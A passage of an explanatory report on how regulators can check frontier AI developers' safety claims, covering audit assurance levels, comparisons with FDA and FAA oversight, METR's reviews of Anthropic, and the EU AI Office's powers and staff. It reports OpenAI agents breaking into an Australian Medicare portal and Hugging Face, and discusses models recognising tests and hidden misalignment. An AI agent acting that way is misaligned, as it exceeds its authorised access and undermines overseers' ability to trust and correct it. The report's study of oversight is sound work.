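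Refusals are also only one layer of protection. The developer may filter requests, watch for suspicious accounts and ban users, so the regulator has to test the complete product, including its filters. Brundage and colleagues warn of "configuration drift", in which a new tool or a looser filter changes the risk even though the model stays the same. They also note that none of these protections would apply if someone stole the model, so a claim about safeguards depends partly on the company's security.

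Testing a product's safeguards requires experienced attackers, days or weeks of their time, and permission to attack the product without losing their accounts. A regulator without any of these has only a refusal rate that the developer measured on requests it chose itself.

### Stating what remains uncertain

The regulator might then conclude: "In eight weeks of testing, the model raised non-experts' success on one simulated network by less than 20 percentage points. Two experts got around the customer version's refusals in seven hours." A careful regulator would also name the model version and the testers' access, and list what the testers did not examine, such as more skilled attackers and other kinds of target. Brundage and colleagues propose that such findings expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example after the developer gives the model a new tool.

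Four proposed AI Assurance Levels are meant to show how far readers can rely on an audit. The table relates them to the four degrees of checking: reading the developer's documents, demanding its data, re-running its tests and designing one's own.

| Assurance level | Time and access | Degrees of checking | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and some internal information | Reading documents, plus limited tests of the auditors' own | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
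| 2, moderate | At least several months; grey-box access, test logs, records and staff interviews | All four, on samples | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | All four, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring; tampered hardware |
| 4, very high | Continuous; also unannounced inspections, checks on chips and several independent teams | All four, with proof that the records are genuine | Entirely new methods of evasion |

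The assurance levels rank audits by how much error and deception they can rule out, not by who controls the evidence, so auditors design their own tests even at the lowest level. A regulator that spent three weeks on its own attack tests would still rely on the developer to supply the right model and describe it honestly. If it stayed for months, checked the logs and re-ran a sample of the fifty attempts, it would be close to the second level.

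The higher levels cover the whole company because an accurate audit of one model can still be misleading about the risk. The regulator might correctly clear the model in the cyber case while the developer's staff use a more capable one that nobody outside the company has seen.

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered the third and fourth not yet feasible, but thought the third might become possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. Each could cost several million dollars a year. The fourth is meant for situations such as an agreement between the United States and China, in which each side would expect the other to cheat.

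### Claims that nobody can verify yet

Even a regulator with unlimited staff and access couldn't verify some claims. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in the world. Many standard tests don't accurately measure the ability they are named after, and good scores don't reliably predict behaviour in use. In one study they cite, models that researchers had trained to sound warm made errors such as giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often than the original models, but scored about as well on standard tests. Mature safety-critical industries often require systems to meet a numerical standard of reliability, but computer scientists can't yet give robust numerical assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

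The first statement in the cyber case is among the easier ones to check, since it compares how people with and without the model perform on a known task. The developer's original wording is harder to check because it covers every serious cyberattack, and no number of failed attacks could confirm it. Barnett and Thiergart think testers may be able to justify their assumptions when the danger is human misuse. They see no current way to justify them for a model acting on its own, which might find a route to harm that no human has considered and that doesn't require the skills tested.

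Developers already make claims of this harder kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that it has failed to detect. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A regulator could examine the argument and repeat the tests, but it would face the same limitation. The problem may also be growing, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

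Claims about the developer's conduct are easier to check. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks that outsiders can verify, now or soon, how much computing a developer uses, roughly where that computing is located, and whether the developer followed its stated safety procedures. A regulator could therefore confirm that a developer searched a model for hidden aims as thoroughly as it promised, but not that the model has none.

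## How far evidence supplied by developers can be relied on

Developers can find out things about their models that nobody outside the company could, because they hold records of training and evaluation runs that no regulator has. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agency learned of this from OpenAI, whose staff had found the incident while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

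The same is true of ordinary testing. When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, and METR (2026) added a few complementary tests of its own. A regulator that ignored the 212 scores would know much less about the model. It is also fair that a company pays to test a product it profits from.

Developers have some reason to be honest, since a false statement can damage their reputation and expose them to lawsuits. They also publish information that makes them look worse. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of one misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" that month. It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous content, and revised an earlier risk rating as a result. Such admissions are fairly credible because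 the company gains little by inventing them. But even a completely honest report would have omitted the gap before Anthropic noticed it.

### Why drug regulators can rely on the applicant's trials

Relying on a company's own tests is normal in medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to approve a drug mainly on trials that the applicant designs, runs and pays for. Moore, Zhang and colleagues (2018) estimated that the main trials behind new drugs had a median cost of $19 million. The FDA could not afford to repeat them all, but it has other ways to check them.

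| What the FDA can rely on | Position of AI regulators in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The company files its trial plan before it gives an experimental drug to people | No general equivalent: developers can choose or change a test after seeing early results |
| The FDA receives data on individual patients and can redo the analysis | The European Commission can demand information; many other authorities depend on cooperation |
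| Inspectors can visit trial sites and compare the data with patients' records | No routine inspections of developers' testing |
| The company can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it | No general approval requirement in the EU or the United States |
| The company must report serious unexpected reactions during trials within 15 days, or seven if they are fatal or life-threatening | Some laws require reports of serious incidents, with varying definitions |

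Research on antidepressants shows how much the first two conditions matter. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with the versions published in medical journals. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and the companies or their researchers published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made the result look positive. As a result, 94% of the trials in the journals appeared to have succeeded, compared with 51% of those in the FDA's files.

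The FDA knew about the missing trials because companies had registered them in advance. An AI regulator that reads only published safety reports, like a doctor who reads only published trials, can't tell how many tests a developer ran but left out, and no other government file would show the number.

The inspector general of the US health department estimated in 2007 that the FDA had inspected about 1% of clinical trial sites over a six-year period. These inspections probably work largely as a deterrent, since a company can't know which sites the FDA will choose. A small AI regulator might likewise get much of the benefit of inspection from a few unannounced checks of developers' records, if it had the legal power to make them.

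The comparison with drug trials also has limits. Developers keep changing their models and the tools around them after testing, while a pill's composition stays the same after the trial. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, which a drug cannot do.

### Misleading without a false statement

Suppose the developer in the cyber case ran its test of fifty attempts on five occasions, with slightly different tools each time, and reported the occasion with the fewest break-ins. Suppose also that the model's true success rate was 8% throughout, twice the reported 4%. A single set of fifty attempts would produce two or fewer break-ins about 23% of the time. The chance that at least one of five sets would do so is:

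1 − (1 − 0.23)⁵ ≈ 0.73

The developer would probably have a reassuring result to report, and every number in the report would be correct. This could happen without anyone intending to deceive. Engineers who get a worrying result have good reasons to look for faults in the test, but they may look less hard when the result is what they hoped for. A developer can also describe a weak attempt at elicitation accurately, and few readers would recognise that it was weak.

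The version tested may also differ from the version that customers get. In April 2025, Meta advertised that its Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second on LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots. The ranked model was an experimental version tuned for conversation, as Meta had noted in its announcement. When LMArena tested the version that people could download, it came 32nd. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) later counted 27 variants that Meta had tested privately on the site before the release, though LMArena disputed parts of the paper. These tests measured quality rather than safety, but a developer could choose among versions in the same way for a safety test.

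Small samples can also mislead. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Its usual tests had become too easy to be conclusive, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Even if all 16 had answered no to a question, the result would be compatible with up to 17% of similar staff answering yes (a 95% upper bound). In its original review in May, METR (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one question as a no.

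METR judged that Anthropic's report reached the right conclusion but did not adequately support it. METR based its agreement on later evidence, including its own tests of the model, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Anthropic had also given METR non-public material for the review. A regulator that could only read the report would have had to accept a weak argument or reject a correct conclusion.

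### Anthropic's "factor of 2"

Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up the company's own research, because faster research could leave less time to find and fix problems before the next model arrives. Anthropic sets this threshold itself, and the contents page of its August 2026 report lists updates to two thresholds, including this one. Anthropic disclosed the changes, and they may have been improvements. But a drug company that wanted to change its definition of success during a trial would usually have to justify the change to the regulator.

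In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less definite in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two and it said that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

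The public wording was true of the central estimate, 1.97, but nobody can measure the speed of research to within 2%. A reader of the public version would have thought that Anthropic was some way below two, when its own figures put it at about two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and concluded in November that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

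Anthropic has a reasonable defence. It thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so "not yet" was its honest best guess, and METR had three more months of data. WGAU's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models.

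METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is a composite of benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

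### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR had much better access than most outside evaluators. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment. They held about fifteen interviews and examined scores for unreleased models, but did not ask to use those models. Of the four degrees of checking, METR mostly used the one in which the evaluator demands the data, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety work and making models more capable.

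The public learned less than METR did. METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow research down. Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

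By contrast, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing. The table compares METR's work for three publications in the autumn of 2026.

| Published | METR's main evidence | Anthropic's rights over the text | What Anthropic did |
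|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September: Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's benchmark scores, a questionnaire and one interview, plus a few tests by METR | To review and edit METR's summary | Published a final text that METR had approved |
| 20 October: misalignment risk | Anthropic's internal risk report | To veto publication or redact any part | No redactions; METR made minor changes after feedback |
| 5 November: speed of research | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | To redact non-public information | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

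Across three cases, Anthropic redacted the most where METR had seen the most. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is unsurprising, since a reviewer who sees few secrets has few to reveal. Deeper access can therefore inform the reviewer without helping the public much to check the result. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

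Anthropic's reason for the redactions is a good argument against publishing the evidence, but a much weaker one against showing it to a regulator. The FDA routinely reads trade secrets, and the law forbids it to pass them on to competitors. An AI regulator with similar confidentiality duties could have read everything METR read, and more. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but endorsed a proposal that the US Congress subpoena the company for the rest of the evidence.

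### Learning of incidents late

The dates in the Medicare case make it look less favourable to developers. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), the agent hacked into the portal and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI had a record of the incident by 12 August and emailed Services Australia on 10 September.

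OpenAI emailed the agency 84 days after the breach. It took up to 55 days to notice what its agent had done, then at least 29 more to tell the agency. A legal deadline counted from the developer's discovery of an incident would have shortened only the second delay. To shorten the first, a regulator would have to check, long before any incident, how well the developer monitors its own agents.

OpenAI said it had wanted to give the affected agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026). Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the company's response (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). In *How we will do better for Australia*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised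 access and for how it had handled the matter afterwards. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to members of parliament and described new internal measures (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

The government was slow as well. OpenAI had written to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. In the meantime, Services Australia's own security staff had confirmed by 15 September that the weakness in the portal was real, which they could do because the portal was theirs. But Australia needed OpenAI's records to find out what the agent had been asked to do, or what else it had tried.

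OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing its earlier training and evaluation runs. It had begun that review after its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July 2026. An EU lawmaker complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. Publishing the news was better than keeping quiet for months, but it meant that the authorities found out when the public did, and from the developer's own account.

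Both incidents involved models that OpenAI was using internally. A regulator that had thoroughly tested the public versions, with their safeguards on, might have found nothing wrong.

### What companies publish about safety

These cases come from two of the companies that disclose the most, so they probably give too favourable a picture of the industry. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, found that almost all leading developers publish test results on their models' abilities, but their reporting on safety and fairness tests is patchy. It also covers the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though changes to the questions and to the companies covered may explain part of the fall.

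Incomplete reporting makes comparison difficult even where each result is accurate. If one developer publishes its score on a test of dangerous chemistry and another publishes its score on a test of hacking, a regulator can't tell which model is safer in either area. It also can't tell whether the second developer skipped the chemistry test or ran it and withheld an unfavorable result.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. In the July 2025 edition, only three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+, and five of the eight companies got a D or lower. The reviewers found some of the largest gaps in risk assessment and information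 sharing.

The institute advocates a position of its own, and its reviewers rely largely on public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. A low grade may therefore mean that a company tests little or that it publishes little, and a regulator that can only read documents cannot tell which.

### What happened when Boeing certified its own aircraft

A regulator with strong powers can still come to depend on a company's evidence, as aviation shows. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

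The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX, but Boeing employees did much of the work. US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's staff to check on the agency's behalf that a design meets the rules. The FAA relies on them because it has too few engineers to check everything and the manufacturer's engineers know the design best. The reasons for relying on AI developers are similar. According to the US transport department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing in early 2012, and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

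The FAA in effect assessed a different version of Boeing's MCAS from the one that went into service. Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed, and its safety assessment described a system that could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but the inspector general found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents describing it, and that key FAA engineers and the officials who set pilot training were unaware of it.

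The FAA also did not see some of Boeing's test results. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. An investigation by the transport committee of the US House of Representatives (2020) found that four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, and found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees in this role, 39% of those who responded reported feeling undue pressure.

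In a January 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Dennis Muilenburg, its chief executive at the time of the crashes, had told the Senate in 2019 that the company had made mistakes. The FAA also made mistakes. After the first crash, it estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one.

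The reforms dealt with both the aircraft and the delegation. MCAS now compares readings from two sensors, activates only once per event, and can't overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls. Congress passed a law in December 2020 that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and changes to them. The FAA must itself check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical feature. It also approves the individual employees who act for it, and managers who interfere with their work can face penalties.

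The FAA has continued to delegate some certification work to Boeing. In 2019, it took back the job of issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX. In September 2025, it let Boeing issue some of them again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks.

An AI regulator could copy some of these rules with fairly few resources. It could require developers to report any change that makes an earlier test out of date, such as new tools or weaker filters, and to submit unfavourable results as well as favourable ones. It could also protect employees who contact it directly. But when the FAA introduced its reforms, it had detailed technical standards, its own test pilots and the power to ground an aircraft. An AI regulator without equivalents could learn that a model had changed and still be unable to judge whether the change mattered.

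## The European Union: new powers and a small evaluation unit

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the legal power to check a developer's safety claim in all four ways, from reading its documents to designing and running new tests. It exercises this power mainly through its AI Office. The rules apply to providers of general-purpose models, which are companies that offer models capable of many different tasks on the EU market. Some of these models are advanced enough to pose a "systemic risk", such as enabling large-scale cyberattacks or escaping human control. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act also requires their providers to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

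### From a request for documents to a fine

If the developer in the cyber case sold its model in the EU and the AI Office had doubts about the forty-page report, the Office would normally start by asking for more information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can demand the documentation the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The records of every attempt would probably qualify, since without them nobody can tell whether the developer tested the model properly. The request must set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer that ran 120 attempts and handed over records of only fifty would therefore take a much bigger legal risk than if it had left the other seventy out of a voluntary report.

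According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if it still lacks the information to judge compliance after requesting it under Article 91, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The panel is a group of 60 independent experts who advise the Office. The Office must consult the member states' representatives on the AI Board, but it doesn't need their consent.

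*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies what access the European Commission can demand. This can include the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for everything the provider's own employees can use. The provider must remove any constraint that would materially impede the evaluation, so the AI Office could presumably insist on a version of the model that does not refuse requests. The Commission can also set minimum speeds and volumes of use, which would help with tests that need thousands of runs.

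The Commission can keep its tests secret by making the provider switch off logging that would record what the testers do. The Future of Life Institute (2026) called for both deep access and a ban on tracking while the regulation was still a draft, arguing that the Commission couldn't detect systemic risks without them. Formally, these powers go well beyond what METR had at Anthropic, where the company could decline individual requests.

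The Commission may also appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. These checks protect independence, but they may shrink an already small pool of testers, because the most experienced ones tend to have worked with developers. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's work three times in the autumn of 2026, might have trouble being appointed, although a recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert.

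If the tests show that the model does help attackers, the European Commission can request that the provider reduce the risk, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw it, according to the Commission's *Article 93* page. The provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. The Commission can require measures against a systemic risk only where an Article 92 evaluation "has given rise to serious and substantiated concern", so the AI Office can't use that power unless it can carry out a convincing evaluation.

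A provider that refuses any of these requests risks a fine. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (ai-act-law.eu) sets the maximum at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million, and one with €100 million up to €15 million. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently and give it at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings.

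In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage and a first examination finds evidence that the provider has broken the Act. It therefore couldn't use this power against a dangerous model whose provider had apparently followed every rule.

| Power | What the AI Office could do in the cyber case | Degree of checking |
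|---|---|---|
| Documents and information (Article 91) | Obtain the report and the records of every attempt | Reading documents and demanding data |
| Evaluation and access (Article 92) | Repeat the fifty attempts, then have a version without refusals attack a different network | Re-running tests and designing new ones |
| Measures (Article 93) | Require stronger safeguards or withdrawal of the model | None, but it lets the Office act on what it finds |
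| Fines (Article 101) | Penalise a refusal, a misleading answer or a breach of the rules | None, but it gives developers a reason to cooperate |

### What developers submit under the Code of Practice

Many developers have agreed to send the AI Office documents routinely by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, so the Office doesn't have to request everything. Independent experts drafted the Code, which the Commission published in July 2025, to give providers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta didn't sign, so it must show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties.

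Under the safety chapter, a signatory gives the AI Office a framework explaining how the signatory assesses risks and decides which ones are acceptable. It also submits a report on each model that poses a systemic risk, normally by the time the model goes on sale. The report contains the signatory's test results and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The signatory can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to approve the report.

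So far this is much like the forty-page report. But the Code also asks for at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and for more if the AI Office requests them. Even five can reveal a lot. In the cyber case, a step limit had cut short thirty of the fifty attempts. The chance that five randomly chosen records would include none of those thirty is:

(20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) / (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 0.007

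An attentive reader would therefore almost certainly see the problem. Rare events are easier to miss, and the five records have only about a 19% chance of including either of the two successful break-ins. The records also wouldn't reveal the seventy unreported attempts if the developer had drawn only from the fifty it reported.

The Code asks signatories to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A company can skip outside testing if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it has to allow for the additional uncertainty when it judges the risk. These exceptions are sensible while testers are scarce, but they make the safeguard weakest for the risks that few outsiders know how to test. The developer also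 chooses the evaluators, whereas the AI Office would choose them in an evaluation under Article 92.

### Thirty-six people, or seventy-one

When enforcement began, several reports put the team at 36 people. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) applied the figure to the unit that evaluates models. The Czech article *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026) applied it to the whole EU-level enforcement team, which has more than 36 people.

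The Commission's own figures suggest that 36 is roughly the size of the AI Safety unit. In late July, a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. Earlier in the year, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 staff. The two counts may differ simply because people joined and left. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined total of 71 for the two units that enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

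These figures don't show how many people can build a test network or draw out a model's full ability. If most of about 40 people have technical backgrounds, the number who can do this work can't be much above 40 and may be closer to 20. METR's review of the speed of research at Anthropic took 27.5 person-weeks. As a rough guide, 20 people who spent half of a 44-week working year on such reviews could finish about 16.

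That would be enough to examine every leading developer at least once a year, so the unit can be useful despite its size. But METR mostly examined existing data, whereas building a test like AISI's hardest network takes months. The AI Office also has to cover chemical and biological weapons, loss of control and manipulation, as well as cyberattacks.

Contractors can do some of this work. The AI Office put out a tender worth €9.08 million in six lots, five of them on specific systemic risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* lists €2 million for the lot on cyberattacks and €1.8 million each for the lots on loss of control and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, will lead the weapons lot, according to its announcement *FAR.AI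 Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Over three years, its consortium will develop risk scenarios and evaluation tools for the AI Office, test models adversarially, and brief the Commission on new developments.

If the cyber contract also lasts three years, it provides about €670,000 a year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a single audit at the second level of assurance would cost $1 million or more, so the contract couldn't pay for a deep outside audit of each new model. It is best understood as a supplement to the AI Office's own staff, who could use the contractors' test methods on many models.

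The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget, and Politis reports that about 40 should become available in the two enforcement units during that year. In July, Virkkunen promised a call for proposals to increase the EU's capacity to evaluate AI, especially in cybersecurity, aiming to have it operational by 2027 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). She also promised a secure platform for testing AI by the end of 2026. The platform is mainly for finding out how hospitals, banks and other critical services can use AI safely in their cyber defences, though the same equipment might help check developers' claims.

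### The first four months

Before August, the Commission had to rely on what developers were willing to share. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model in the spring because of the model's hacking abilities, it briefed the Commission on "technical details around the cyber capabilities and risks", according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. It also offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, described this reliance on negotiated access as a sign of Europe's technological dependency.

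The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August, three weeks after getting them, when it sent formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that they had the title "Simple request for information" but weren't simple. He is a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU. From the requests, he infers that the Office expects providers to have:

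- checked whether their model counts as general-purpose and whether it poses a systemic risk
- drafted the required documentation
- appointed a representative
- signed the Code of Practice or complied in another way

Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their Article 55 duties, which include testing.

These are mostly questions about whether a company has the right documents and procedures, with some about its safety work. They fall under the first two degrees of checking. They are a sensible place to start, particularly because the Office may need to show that written information is insufficient before it can evaluate a model for compliance. Under EU competition law, a company can ignore a "simple request" without being fined, but the AI Act has no such exception.

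*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), published in early October, lists no Article 92 evaluation in its enforcement news. The Commission could have started one without announcing it, since Article 92 doesn't require an announcement. Four months is also a short time to send requests, read the answers, negotiate secure access and run tests. The public record shows that the AI Office has begun demanding information, but not that it has tested a model under its new powers.

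Some critics think the Office should have moved faster. According to Uuk, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission worked too slowly for AI. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the Parliament, wanted the Office to use its powers more actively after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

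That incident also exposed a possible legal gap. Uuk cites *New York Times* reporting that enforcement was uncertain in this case because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. More engineers wouldn't solve this problem, since if the exemption applies, the AI Office may have no clear right to examine a model that only the company's own staff use.

Others focus on resources. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French nonprofit, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. SaferAI belongs to FAR.AI's consortium, so it has an interest in a well-funded AI Office, but concentrating a small staff on the largest risks is still good advice. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU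 AI Office Actually Have?*. The two enforcement units will have about 110 staff if they receive all the proposed posts.

The Commission says it is enforcing the law and hiring. Its official told Soares that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers, and Virkkunen has said that the EU will keep enforcing its rules while seeking an international agreement. A cooperative approach might get better information from developers, at least those that want to comply. It might also reflect political pressure. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Most of the developers the AI Office would need to test are American, so its independence depends partly on whether the Commission is willing to accept the consequences he threatened.

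### Twenty-seven countries, one testing unit

Member states supervise most other AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists uses that the Act treats as high-risk, such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications, decides who gets a loan or helps with robot-assisted surgery. National authorities will check many of these systems, but the main rules for them don't apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Until then, the authorities mostly enforce the Act's bans on harmful practices and its rules on labelling AI-generated content. They share this work with the AI Office, which supervises systems from the same company as the underlying model and systems within very large online platforms and search engines.

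Each member state was supposed to name a single contact point for supervision by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of one, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. More may have done so since. In August 2026, the European Commission still said in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that effective enforcement would depend on member states properly designating their authorities and giving them adequate resources.

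Whether a country has submitted a notification is weak evidence of whether it has a capable regulator. A country with a capable regulator may not have submitted one because its parliament was slow to pass the necessary law, and a ministry can quickly name a contact point without hiring an engineer.

Readiness indices can easily miss these differences. The World Internet Conference, for example, counts EU regulations for each member state in its sample. Suppose an index gives all 27 member states full marks for having a law that lets a public authority test frontier models. Because they share the same law and the same authority, the index would in effect count the 38 people in the AI Safety unit 27 times, although an equal division would give each country 1.4 of them. A country with an experienced national regulator would also get the same marks as one that hadn't yet chosen an authority.

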